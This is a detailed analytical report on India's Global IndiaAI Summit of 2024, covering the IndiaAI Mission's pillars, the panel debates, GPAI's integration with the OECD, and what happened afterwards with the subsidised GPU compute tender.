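# The Global IndiaAI Summit 2024 in New Delhi

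## What was the Global IndiaAI Summit, and who took part?

The Global IndiaAI Summit was a conference on artificial intelligence that India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) held at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024. In public sessions, officials, companies and researchers discussed the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, then four months old. In closed meetings, members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which India chaired that year, agreed to combine their work with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich countries.

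### The IndiaAI Mission and GPAI

India's Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with an outlay of Rs 10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million), according to PMIndia's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem*. The money covers five years, a minister told the upper house of Parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024), that December. At the exchange rate then, roughly 83 rupees to the dollar, the outlay comes to $1.25 billion, or $250 million a year. IndiaAI (2024), the government unit that runs the Mission, put it at $11.2 billion in an article on the summit's opening day, which is about nine times too high.

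The Mission has seven parts, which the government calls pillars. Seven of the twelve side sessions on the summit agenda (IndiaAI, 2024) had titles beginning with "IndiaAI", and each corresponded to a different pillar.

| Pillar | Purpose | Session at the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Build a pool of 10,000 or more graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run, with private partners | India's Infrastructure Readiness for AI |
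| Innovation Centre | Develop Indian multimodal models and models for particular sectors | Large Language Models |
| Datasets Platform | Give startups and researchers one place to find non-personal data | Data Ecosystem |
| Application Development Initiative | Promote applications for problems that ministries and states put forward | Real World AI Solutions |
| FutureSkills | Add AI courses from undergraduate to doctoral level and open data and AI labs in smaller cities | Empowering Talent through AI Education & Skilling |
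| Startup Financing | Ease the access of deep-tech AI startups to funds | From Seed to Scale |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Support responsible-AI projects, including Indian tools, self-assessment checklists and governance frameworks | Ensuring Safety, Trust, and Governance in the AI Age |

Most of the other five sessions were more closely tied to GPAI. The partnership dates from 2020 and brings governments together with experts from science, industry and civil society to promote trustworthy AI, according to MeitY's *GPAI Convening on Global Health and AI* (2024). It had 29 members, according to Digital India's *Global IndiaAI Summit*, and one presides each year as lead chair. One session covered health, which was already a GPAI priority, and another, on agriculture, followed up an online GPAI meeting. A third dealt with sharing AI resources between countries, and a fourth with the Global South,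 the summit's term for developing countries. The last, on civil servants' AI skills, would have fitted under FutureSkills.

### Programme, expo and attendance

After an opening ceremony on the morning of 3 July, the side sessions ran mostly two at a time. The ministry streamed them live, though the agenda marks the Global South round table as invitation only. GPAI's Executive Council met late that morning and its Ministerial Council in the afternoon. Anyone who sat through both meetings missed most of four of the first day's six sessions, those on language models, health, applications and infrastructure.

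Sixteen exhibitors showed products at an expo held alongside the summit. The official summit report from GPAI (2024) lists a caller-ID app, a drafting tool for lawyers, a dubbing service and a company that tracks highway construction with drones. Qure.ai, one of the more established exhibitors, sells software that helps doctors find tuberculosis, lung cancer and stroke. One exhibitor labelled a startup was a team from two public institutions, the All India Institute of Medical Sciences and the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which had built the cancer platform iOncology.ai. In tests on more than 1,500 patients, its models agreed with clinicians' diagnoses a little over 75 percent of the time, a rate far too low for unsupervised use.

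GPAI counted 2,000 people in person and more than 10,000 online, and the two figures were later added together. FinTech BizNews' *INDIAai Mission* (2024) had a heading about 12,000 "global AI experts and practitioners", although its text gave 2,000 people in person and two different online totals, around 9,000 and over 10,000. The heading counted the online audience as experts and practitioners, whereas GPAI had called them "AI enthusiasts". Etemaad Daily's *Global India AI Summit 2024 concludes at Bharat Mandapam in New Delhi* (2024) attributed the 12,000 to the ministry, and *Artificial Intelligence Appreciation Day* (2024), an explainer from the government's Press Information Bureau, repeated it two weeks later. The 2,000 is the better measure of the summit's size, although it too is the organisers' own count.

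### How good is the record?

Most of the surviving detail about the sessions comes from GPAI's report, which needs careful reading. The paragraph under each speaker's name is the organisers' paraphrase, not a transcript, even where it is in the first person. The report was also compiled in haste. It uses nearly the same list of topics, including India's PARAM supercomputers, to summarise three different sessions, one of them the session on safety. A foreword attributed to the minister contains the garbled phrase "the risks, which are AI bricks".

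The agenda is also not a reliable record of who spoke. It lists the British computer scientist Wendy Hall on the data panel, but GPAI's account of that panel does not mention her.

There was little independent reporting to fill the gaps, and critical coverage is hard to find. NDTV's *India Gives The Voice To Global South On AI Global Forums* (2024) and Bureaucrats India's *Two days' Global INDIAai Summit 2024 concludes* (2024) both closely followed the ministry's own account of its success. The useful exception is Gupta's article for Entrepreneur India, *India's Road Map Towards Building Foundation LLMs in India*, which quotes the language-model panel directly. IndiaAI's article has the fullest quotations from the opening ceremony.

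### The opening ceremony

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister for electronics and IT, told the audience that a year of enthusiasm had brought a realisation about "the dangers, the risks, and the threats to our social institutions", and that countries needed some common principles for responding. According to GPAI's summary, the minister also promised public investment in shared platforms on which anyone could build AI products.

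S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, admitted that the summit was unusual, but the sources differ on why. IndiaAI reports that he called an AI summit in India unusual. His foreword to the official report applies the remark to a *mid-year* summit, which makes more sense because GPAI's ministers had already met in New Delhi in 2023. In both versions, he justifies the summit by saying that "things in AI are changing so rapidly that we need to catch up".

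Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, called the summit a milestone and noted that India had completed six months as GPAI's chair. Abhishek Singh, the additional secretary at MeitY, said the meeting's task was to work through the seven pillars and find the best ways to carry them out. Singh also expected GPAI to work more closely with the OECD and the Global South. Hiroshi Yoshida, a vice-minister in Japan's communications ministry, backed India's emphasis on developing countries and wanted international work on AI to reach beyond the G7. Yoshida had in mind the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's guidelines for developers of advanced AI. The number of countries supporting it had grown to 53, and India was among the first to join.

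Srinivas Narayanan, a vice president of OpenAI, said the company was "reducing the cost of intelligence" and praised India's developers. The only real doubt came from Debjani Ghosh, president of NASSCOM, the trade body of India's software industry. Ghosh said AI might change whole economies, but it had also drawn astronomical sums with no clear sign of a return, and companies and countries were moving "from the peak of AI hype to a much more sobering reality". The official report paraphrased this as "reconciliation of the investment with the return on investment", which a reader could easily take for a point about accounting. Other sharp remarks may have been obscured in the same way in sessions for which the organisers' paraphrase is the only source.

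### What kind of language model does India need?

The panel on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came closest to an argument. The panellists all agreed that existing models serve India poorly, but they differed on what was missing. Neither the press nor the organisers recorded anyone attacking another panellist's position.

Mohit Sewak of the chipmaker NVIDIA emphasized scale. A language model reads text as tokens, fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. When the vocabulary holds few fragments from a language, the model has to split that language's words into many small pieces, so each sentence takes more computation to process. Sewak counted 123 languages and over 10,500 dialects in India, and compared this with models that handle at most 100 languages with a vocabulary of 254,000 tokens. Gupta quotes Sewak as saying that a real Indian model would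 need "tens of trillions of tokens of data across these languages".

Ganesh Ramakrishnan of IIT Bombay, who works on the publicly funded BharatGPT project, took the opposite approach. Because text in most Indian languages is scarce, Ramakrishnan wanted algorithms that get more out of the little there is. The two positions conflict more than the panel's polite tone suggests. If Sewak was right about the quantity needed, no algorithm then on offer was likely to close the gap alone, but the tokens Sewak asked for did not exist if Ramakrishnan was right about the scarcity. According to dasarpai's *Panel Discussion*, a blogger's notes on the session and a weak source, Sewak suggested generating synthetic data, and Ramakrishnan suggested exploiting the similarities between Indian languages.

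Neither remedy would have satisfied Kalika Bali of Microsoft, who complained that models have an "outsider's view" of Indian culture, because their training material is mostly Western, and that their knowledge of it can be superficial. More text helps only if it comes from inside the culture, and synthetic text from an existing model would presumably repeat the outsider's view. Bali also said, "I do not think that we can ever have a bias-free system". Readers can check the paraphrases of Bali, at least, against Microsoft Research's *Session on IndiaAI* (2024), a video of Bali's part in the discussion.

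Pratyush Kumar, co-founder of the Indian model developer Sarvam AI, emphasised openness and credited Bhashini, the government's language-translation programme, with showing that open-source AI for Indian languages could work at scale. According to GPAI's summary, Kumar asked for open tools and know-how as well as open data and models. Shalini Kapoor of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, emphasised practical use, saying that people would judge a model by whether it met a need at an affordable running cost. Kapoor also said that no single model would dominate, so regions should have their own.

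The summit thus left open whether India should build one large model or many small ones, which matters for how the Innovation Centre spends its money. The two accounts of Sewak's remarks differ. Gupta quotes him on "a real Indian LLM", while GPAI reports that he argued one model could never be enough. The organisers later favoured several models, listing "Multi-LLM models" among the summit's insights.

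### Where the data would come from

Like the language-model panel, speakers at the concurrent health session and at the second day's sessions on data and agriculture raised the lack of good data. On the data panel, Avik Sarkar of the Indian School of Business wanted Indian datasets to grow from millions of items to billions, and pointed to regional newspaper archives and All India Radio recordings as material nobody had yet used properly. Gaurav Godhwani of CivicDataLab, a group that opens up public data, thought much data already existed but was hard to find, out of date or in incompatible formats. Godhwani cited Assam, where combining scattered datasets had made a flood-preparedness model possible. Kavita Bhatia, IndiaAI's chief operating officer, said the Mission's platform would give access first to researchers and academics, for training Indian models. This account comes from GPAI's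 report.

The health session took longer to prepare than the others because MeitY had held a domestic consultation on 3 June and brought three of its themes (data, digital infrastructure and regulation) to the summit. The central finding of MeitY's separate report is that models from rich countries may fail elsewhere because disease patterns and health systems differ. By contrast, one local model uses the records of half a million Indian tuberculosis patients to predict who will do badly, so that doctors can treat them early. GPAI paraphrased Basant Garg of the National Health Authority as saying that private providers create about half of India's health records and should share the duty to open them. Company founders complained about licensing and lack of funds. The participants recommended regular audits of models, open-source models for health and an "AI playbook", but did not say who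 would produce them or by when.

Sai Gole, co-founder of the agricultural advisory company BharatAgri, gave the only firm cost figure, estimating that a single model takes USD 2 to 3 million and 20 scientists working for four years on four datasets. The government's answer is AgriStack, a system that will link each farmer's identity, land, crops and benefits under one number, with the farmer's consent. The non-profit Wadhwani AI described CottonAce, a smaller tool already in use, which tells cotton growers when to spray against pests and had reached about 116,000 farmers.

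### Money for startups

Amitabh Kant, India's chief negotiator at the G20, told the startup session that Rs 2,000 crore of the Mission's budget, a little under a fifth, would go to deep-tech startups. Outlook Business' *India AI Mission gets Rs 2,000 Crore Fr Start-Ups* shows that an official had already given the press this figure before the financial year began in April.

It is less clear whether public money was what had been missing. The moderator, Chandra Srikanth of the news site Moneycontrol, raised the common view that Indian venture capitalists avoid the risky bets their American counterparts make on AI. Rajan Anandan of the venture firm Peak XV replied that the firm had made over 25 AI investments in the previous year, and argued that India tends to start late and then overtake others, as it did in digital payments. Mayuresh Raut of Seafund came closest to the worry Ghosh had raised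 at the opening ceremony, saying, in GPAI's paraphrase, that it was easy to hand out money and hardware but hard to create value.

### Skills, and the case for less AI

Participants in the skills session broadly agreed that AI teaching should start young and that countries should recognise each other's certificates. In the session on civil servants, Surendra Nath Tripathi, head of the Indian Institute of Public Administration, compared India's 16 officials per thousand people with 36 in the United States and 137 in the Netherlands, and concluded that AI could let India offer comparable services without hiring. Prakash Kumar, who runs a centre at the Wadhwani Foundation that trains officials, was less enthusiastic, saying that many problems in government need only simple IT and that officials often enter data without checking its quality, which no AI model will fix. Kumar's centre judges its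 training by how many projects the trainees go on to start. Kumar told the skills session that a tenth of India's 3.6 million government officials had completed the introductory course on emerging technology.

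## What did GPAI's members agree in New Delhi?

GPAI's members agreed to combine their partnership with the OECD's work on AI, under the GPAI name and with every OECD country as a member. Ministers announced this "integrated partnership" at the summit, but their officials had settled almost all of it by the end of June 2024, when the agreement to host GPAI's secretariat expired.

### Why GPAI needed a new arrangement

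The secretariat had worked from the OECD since GPAI's launch in 2020, under an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD that was to end in December 2023. Members spent 2023 negotiating a replacement without success, so they extended the existing agreement to 30 June 2024 to allow more time. GPAI's concept note on its own future gives this history but does not explain why the talks failed (GPAI, 2024).

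GPAI's problems began earlier, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a commentary that welcomes the new arrangement. Canada and France had wanted an independent institution that they would lead, and they set up centres in Montreal and Paris to run the expert groups. Other members felt that the two founders controlled everything. GPAI was also short of money, because governments find it hard to fund another government's centre and it had attracted members by keeping contributions small or voluntary, and staff kept leaving. The experts thought their job was to advise on policy, while the United States and some large European countries wanted them only to build practical tools. The OECD's own expert network was producing work that governments used, such as a definition of AI, and it drew experts away from GPAI. The Montreal and Paris centres might give a different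 account, but the failed hosting talks suggest that GPAI was fragile.

### A decision made before the ministers met

At GPAI's December 2023 summit, members welcomed the chair's proposal for a small working group on the partnership's future. The group began with 18 members and met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it gave GPAI's Executive Council two options: keep the existing structure but move the secretariat out of the OECD, or create a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Council chose the joint body the same day and asked that GPAI keep its identity and brand.

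Only details remained to be settled when the Executive Council approved a draft on 4 June, on condition that the secretariat clarify the role of the expert centres, of which there were now three (in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo). One member then asked for clearer wording on members' equal standing and on who would oversee the budget. The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June and sent it to ministers, who had until 28 June to comment in writing and were counted as approving if they did not reply.

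The published papers record no objection from any member. The closest thing to an objection is the request about equal standing and the budget, points that matter most to countries outside the OECD. GPAI's concept note does not name the member that made the request.

The official account of the ministers' meeting, Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024), credits the consensus to "extensive discussions and deliberations". Ministers had little left to decide, though they may well have discussed it at length. The plan attached to their declaration was the same revision that the Executive Council had approved a week earlier. The July meeting was an extra, "exceptional" one that India had offered to host. Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024), published on the afternoon of the meeting, cited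 government insiders as saying that the main countries had already agreed. Its headline also said they backed GPAI as "the global AI regulator", but neither the plan nor the declaration gives GPAI any power to regulate.

### How the integrated partnership works

The plan created four bodies, with a dedicated secretariat at the OECD to support them.

| Body | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers | Sets the general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions, normally once a year |
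| Plenary | All member governments | Decides on the work programme, budget, publications and new members, at least twice a year |
| Steering Group | Interested governments, the expert centres and groups such as business and trade unions | Prepares proposals for the Plenary, about once a month, but decides nothing |
| Expert community | Specialists from government, companies, universities and civil society | Gives advice and works on projects |

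The Plenary decides by consensus, so a single government can block a publication or a new member. Business, civil society, trade unions and the expert centres can speak there but have no part in decisions. If Brookings is right that the centres in Montreal and Paris used to oversee all the substantive work, they now have a smaller role. They can still run projects of their own, but without money from the partnership's budget, under a separate "affiliated" brand, and only after members have had three weeks to comment.

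The expert community combines GPAI's experts with those of the OECD. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, told the summit that GPAI had around 250 experts and the OECD had 400 to 500. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now gives the combined total as over 500, so many people either belonged to both groups or have since left.

Members take part on an "equal footing", which the concept note defines as making no distinctions between them "in any aspect of the operation" of the partnership. This includes secretariat jobs, which the OECD was arranging to open to citizens of every member country.

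The exception is the secretariat's funding, most of which comes from the OECD's core budget. Members that do not pay into that budget owe EUR 20,000 a year, down from EUR 54,000 under the old system. The partnership approves its own budget, which then becomes part of the OECD's budget. Only OECD members adopt the OECD's budget, so India, which is not one, has a full say in the partnership's approval but no say in the final adoption.

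The partnership started with 44 countries: the OECD's 38 members and six others, which the OECD lists as Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The European Union also takes part but is not one of the 44.

### Was it a merger into the OECD?

The New Delhi Declaration, which GPAI (2024) issued at the summit, mentions GPAI's "unique and independent identity" in paragraph 6 and announces "an integrated partnership with the OECD" in paragraph 9. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile.

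In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), also adopted in New Delhi, ministers wrote that they "reaffirm our dedication" to strengthening GPAI's independent identity. At the 2024 summit, less than seven months later, they only recognised that earlier text, "where we stated our dedication" to it, without renewing the commitment. In the same paragraph, they did reaffirm their 2023 promise to seek a diverse membership with a focus on low- and middle-income countries. The organisers obscured this difference in GPAI's summit report, where they wrote that the independent identity "is emphasized".

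The OECD and governments also described the outcome differently. The OECD (2024) announced that the two organisations were "joining forces". The Government of Slovenia's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024) says GPAI "has merged with" the OECD, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote of support "to integrate GPAI into the OECD structure". The declaration uses "merging" only for the expert groups.

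The arrangement can reasonably be called a merger. Members rejected the option of moving the secretariat out of the OECD. The partnership now follows the OECD's rules of procedure and financial regulations, and the OECD hosts its website. Countries that join GPAI complete the process by exchanging letters with the OECD.

But GPAI had relied on the OECD for its secretariat from the start, so it had less independence to lose than the 2023 declaration implied. The OECD's members also gave up some control, because six outside countries can now block decisions on joint work that OECD members mostly pay for. Those six also gained a way to influence the OECD's own policymaking. Brookings expects GPAI's work to feed directly into OECD recommendations, which are not binding but can shape national policy.

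It is therefore fair to call the change a merger of staff, money and rules. The phrase "into the OECD" is less accurate for how the partnership makes decisions, because Senegal, which is not an OECD member, can block a proposal as easily as the United States can.

### Sharing AI resources

India's project within GPAI did less well. In December 2023, ministers had supported its plan to promote fairer access to computing power, datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds. India calls the plan Collaborative AI on Global Partnership (CAIGP), and the summit had a session on it. Under IndiaAI's agenda, participants were to find "institutional mechanisms" for sharing AI resources through GPAI and work out who would do what.

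The session began at 5 pm on 3 July, too late to influence the declaration, because the ministers' meeting was scheduled to end half an hour earlier. In the declaration, ministers wrote only of "bridging the digital divides within and between countries" and did not mention CAIGP or access to computing power.

Sushil Pal, a joint secretary at MeitY, told the session that AI needed the kind of push India had given its public digital systems for identity and payments. Pal also warned developing countries not to come late to AI standards, as they had to internet standards. Anirudh Suri, an investor, doubted that fair access would be enough. Suri argued that countries without a competitive AI industry would have no say in the rules, and that to compete they needed computing power, research, talent, control of their data and support for entrepreneurs. Building an industry is harder than sharing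 resources, because a country can get chips or datasets from a partner but has to develop the industry at home.

Rudra Chaudhuri, director of the think tank Carnegie India, disagreed that the agenda was already fixed, and described a Nigerian diplomat who wanted to know what practical use AI would be. Mathieu Marcotte of the Montreal centre said that countries agreed on solutions and then failed to carry them out, partly for lack of political will, and suggested starting with very small projects.

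The panel included people from NVIDIA, AMD, Amazon's AWS and Microsoft, but no official from any developing country other than India. In GPAI's account of the session, nobody offers to share chips, data or money.

### Does India speak for the Global South?

Other developing countries took part in a closed round table the next morning, with delegates from Brazil, Cuba, Malaysia, Morocco, Namibia, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa and Sri Lanka. Of these, only Brazil and Senegal belonged to GPAI.

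The agenda included "the possibility of creating a new multilateral organisation" to give the Global South a voice. It was odd for GPAI's chair to suggest this the day after linking GPAI to the OECD. In the keynote, Krishnan of MeitY called for more developing countries to join GPAI itself.

The delegates did not agree on a new AI body, and the organisers recorded no decision. Gabriel Sinimbo, Namibia's high commissioner, said the Global South needed an AI organisation of its own. Morocco's delegate wanted a global one, arguing that an organisation only for the Global South would be too narrow. Malaysia's delegate preferred to make better use of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. South Africa's chargé d'affaires, Cedrick Crowley, complained that most AI forums were in the Global North and urged developing countries to unite, but GPAI's summary does not specify how.

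The organisers listed among the summit's outcomes that Global South countries "acknowledged and appreciated the role of India". The summaries of the nine delegations' remarks contain no such thanks. The praise comes mostly from Indian officials, although Sheehan, speaking for the OECD at the CAIGP session, also credited India with trying to be a gateway to the Global South. At least four of the seven foreign speakers they named were diplomats from embassies or high commissions. Their attendance is weak evidence that their governments wanted India to represent them.

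India's claim still has some basis. Mahaveer Singhvi of India's foreign ministry told the round table that more than 119 countries had taken no part in any global discussion of AI, and the meeting gave at least a few developing countries a chance to be heard. The lower fee and equal standing also benefit any poorer country that joins.

India wanted to reduce the dominance of European Union countries in GPAI and to reach 65 members by February 2025, according to Firstpost. The integration at first made GPAI larger but also more European. The old partnership had 29 members, made up of 28 countries and the European Union. The 16 countries that joined in July 2024 were all OECD members. Thirteen were European, and the other three were Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. The share of countries from outside the OECD therefore fell from 21 percent to 14 percent.

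### The partnership since July 2024

The new Plenary first met in November 2024, and the Council met in Belgrade on 4 December. In the declaration from that meeting, GPAI (2024) confirmed that its official name was still GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". Ministers also supported Serbia's "continued effort to drive consensus on its new model", which suggests that members had not settled everything in New Delhi.

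GPAI's (2024) summary record of the Belgrade meeting lists delegations from 36 of the 44 countries, including all six from outside the OECD. It also includes a suggestion to cite the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Ministers had reaffirmed that text in New Delhi five months earlier, but the larger membership could not reach consensus on mentioning it, so the chair left it out. One delegation needed more time for approval at home, so the Council could not formally adopt the declaration that day.

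The chair announced that the Council would next meet in Bratislava at the end of 2025. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists no declaration from Bratislava, and none later than Belgrade's. On 20 February 2026 the Council met in New Delhi again, alongside India's AI Impact Summit, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs. In its summary of that meeting, GPAI (2026) reported that ministers "underlined the success of the integrated partnership", which they had created themselves.

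The members' list of projects looks much like an OECD programme. It includes the OECD's database of AI policies, its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and a system for AI developers to report how they follow the G7's code of conduct. Two other projects are closer to what India had asked for: a policy toolkit that GPAI is developing with non-member countries, and a study of AI in agriculture, a subject that ministers had made a GPAI priority in 2023. GPAI also plans to publish live data on computing capacity. This data can show how unequal access is, but CAIGP was meant to share the computing power itself.

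The Council also welcomed two new members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, which brought the total to 46 countries. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) presented the accession as part of the kingdom's efforts to shape global AI governance. Both newcomers are high-income countries, though some would count Saudi Arabia as part of the Global South. No low- or middle-income country from outside the OECD has joined since the New Delhi summit, and Senegal is still the only African member.

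It is unclear whether poorer countries applied and failed or never applied. The fee is small for a government, but the other conditions may be harder to meet. A country has to adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI, show that it plays an active role in responsible AI based on human rights, have experts to nominate, and win the consent of every existing member.

China has set up a new multilateral organisation of the kind the round table discussed. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, as reported in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Ten of the founders are African and twelve are Asian. The signatories include Cuba, which had spoken at the round table, and two GPAI members, Brazil and Serbia.

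## What was promised on computing power, and what followed?

At the summit, Ashwini Vaishnaw promised that the government would procure at least 10,000 GPUs through a public-private partnership. By March 2026, companies had committed almost four times that number. Seven months later, an official admitted that too few people in India were using them.

### The promise

Vaishnaw told the opening ceremony that the Mission would launch "in the next 2-3 months", according to Deccan Chronicle's *India to procure AI GPUs within 2-3 months* (2024). D'Cruze's *‘We will launch India AI mission’* (2024) quotes a looser deadline from the same speech, "in the coming few months". Vaishnaw also promised a shared platform, modelled on India's identity and payment systems, that would give everyone computing power, datasets, protocols and legal frameworks, according to Inc42's *India Will Engage Startups For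 AI-Centric Digital Public Infrastructure* (2024).

Abhishek Singh of MeitY explained the next day that private companies would buy and run the public platform's GPUs, while the government would pay part of each user's bill. Users would choose their own hardware, such as NVIDIA's H100 or Intel's cheaper Gaudi 2, because Singh thought startups were the best judges of what they needed. Officials would check only that nobody resold subsidised time (Mishra, *Govt to use 50% of India AI mission funds for GPU procurement*, 2024). The state avoids owning chips that go out of date, but the arrangement works only if companies expect enough customers to justify the investment.

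Singh said the government had set aside almost Rs 5,000 crore for this. That is about Rs 50 lakh (a lakh is 100,000), or $60,000, for each of 10,000 GPUs. The money was to subsidise the use of GPUs, not to buy them, although Mishra's headline uses the word "procurement". Companies later bid an average of about Rs 115 per GPU-hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Covering 40 percent of that costs Rs 46, so Rs 50 lakh would subsidise one GPU running day and night for 12 years. The government could therefore afford a much larger pool than Vaishnaw had promised.

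### Would 10,000 GPUs be enough?

Sambit Sahu of Krutrim, the AI company linked to the ride-hailing firm Ola, told the infrastructure session that the 10,000 GPUs would not be enough. According to GPAI's summary, Sahu said OpenAI had used more than 25,000 GPUs for GPT-4o, which Sahu put at a trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). OpenAI has not published either figure. Sahu was probably right about models of that size, especially as many users would have to share the 10,000 GPUs. But Indian developers have aimed for smaller models. Sarvam AI, which received 4,096 of the Mission's GPUs, has since launched a model with 105 billion parameters, about a tenth of the size Sahu cited.

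Sunil Gupta, who runs the data-centre company Yotta, said GPUs were scarce and expensive in India because there were few AI companies to rent them, and that the scarcity and high prices in turn kept the number of AI companies low, so somebody had to invest first. He thought most funded startups could afford $2.50 an hour, but that students, researchers and very young startups might need help, and he wanted any subsidy to go directly to users. That would also benefit Yotta, since users could spend the subsidy only on computing time.

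Gupta also argued that low operating costs would let India compete with the rest of the world on price. But Gaurav Aggarwal of Reliance Jio said that hardware and related infrastructure make up 60 percent of the cost of deploying GPUs. He said the other 40 percent goes on data centres, power, internet, security and other running costs, which are cheaper in India. Halving those costs would cut the total by only a fifth. Aggarwal therefore wanted India to make more of the hardware itself.

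Several speakers wanted "sovereignty" over AI infrastructure but defined it differently. Ranganath Sadasiv of HPE, which sells servers, defined it as control over data that matters to an organisation or a country. Rohini Srivathsa of Microsoft balanced control against the speed of innovation. Vishal Dhupar of NVIDIA cared most that Indian companies build AI in India, and said the country already had the skills, the people and a way to get computing power. Hirdey Vikram of Netweb, an Indian server maker, wanted locally produced hardware. India could meet Dhupar's definition while depending entirely on NVIDIA's chips, but meeting Vikram's would require buying servers from companies like Netweb.

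At least eight of the twelve speakers worked for companies that sold chips, servers or cloud services, so their support for more spending on infrastructure is unsurprising. One exception was A.K. Nath of the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, the state body that builds India's PARAM supercomputers. Nath called investment in infrastructure the straightforward part. The most important point of the session turned out to be his warning that somebody would have to keep monitoring whether people used the infrastructure efficiently.

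### The tender

MeitY invited bids on 16 August 2024, six weeks after the summit. Vaishnaw met the deadline for launching the Mission, if inviting bids counts as a launch. Providing the computing power took longer. Over 50 providers attended a meeting about the tender that month, according to Digital India Corporation's *MeitY accelerates empanelment of agencies to provide AI compute and services*, and the ministry then extended the bidding deadline to November. Nineteen companies bid, and ten passed the technical evaluation, including Jio and Yotta, which were both represented on the summit panel. The ministry opened the ten companies' financial bids on 22 January 2025 and published the prices eight days later in *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025).

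The tender set a separate price for each type of chip. The lowest bidder won a place first, and any other bidder could join by matching its price, so users could choose among suppliers at the same price. The Mission then paid up to 40 percent of the cost for eligible users, much as Gupta had wanted.

A second round of bidding followed in the spring. The table shows the lowest bids for renting one chip on demand, in rupees per hour and before any subsidy.

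| Chip | January 2025 | MeitY's "market price" | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 170 | 480 | 153 |
| NVIDIA H200 SXM | 140 | 645 | 140 |
| AMD MI300X | 210 | 378 | 168 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 64 | 110 | 58 |

The market prices that make the discounts look enormous are doubtful. The ministry itself put the cost of computing abroad at $2.30 to $3 an hour, according to Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*. That is roughly Rs 200 to Rs 260, about half the Rs 480 market price in the ministry's price list. The list also gives a market price for eight H100s that is 23 times the price of one. Even so, an H100 in India cost only about Rs 102 an hour after a 40 percent subsidy, around half the foreign price or less.

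Many of the reductions in May came from a newcomer, Cyfuture. Its on-demand bids were exactly 10 percent below the January prices for the H100 SXM and Gaudi 2, and exactly 20 percent below for the MI300X. Cyfuture seems to have discounted the published prices rather than worked from its own costs. The lower prices are good for users, but prices set this way may not leave providers much profit.

### Onboarded, installed, allotted and used

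Official announcements mostly count GPUs that the Mission has "onboarded", meaning that a provider has agreed to supply them at the set price. The second round added 15,916 to the existing 18,417, for a total of 34,333, according to MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). In March 2026, Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, gave the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, a figure of 38,231 GPUs and a subsidised price of around Rs 65 an hour, according to Lokmat Times (2026). That price is close to the Rs 69 left after taking 40 percent off Business Standard's average bid of Rs 115.

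GPUs could be counted as onboarded well before they were installed. In March 2025, the government measured its progress towards 10,000 GPUs by how many the selected bidders had offered, according to its answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025). By mid-June, providers had installed about 17,300, half of the 34,333, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* (2025), which relies on an Economic Times story. Jio and CtrlS, both first-round winners, had not yet installed theirs, but they had until 7 August to do so. More recent or official counts of installed GPUs are hard to find.

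IndiaAI had allotted far fewer GPUs to users, 4,423 by about mid-2025, according to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a press story that survives as a repost on a phone maker's forum. The repost is a weak source, but Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* gives the same subsidy total, Rs 111.85 crore. It also says the ministry had "allocated" over 34,000 GPUs, but that is the number onboarded. If the forum's figure is right, only about 13 percent of the onboarded GPUs had been allotted to users.

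Sarvam had 4,096 of the 4,423 GPUs. The government had chosen it from 67 applicants to build an Indian language model and gave it the GPUs for six months, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. Yotta supplied them at a cost of Rs 246.71 crore, or just under Rs 140 per GPU-hour. That is about a third less than the $2.50 that Gupta had called affordable at the summit.

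It is unclear how much of this bill the government paid. Outlook Business reported that companies building foundation models, large general-purpose models on which others build applications, get a 100 percent subsidy, but it put Sarvam's subsidy at Rs 98.68 crore, exactly 40 percent of the bill. Some of the support may also become an investment, because the government could take a 1 to 2 percent stake in Sarvam through convertible instruments linked to the computing subsidy, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

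Actual GPU use is the hardest thing to measure. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours, Prasada told the Lok Sabha, as reported in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). This total cannot show how busy the whole pool is, because it counts the hours users may take, whether or not they do. It also cannot include all of Sarvam's allotment, since six months on 4,096 GPUs comes to about 177 lakh hours, nearly twice the sanctioned total.

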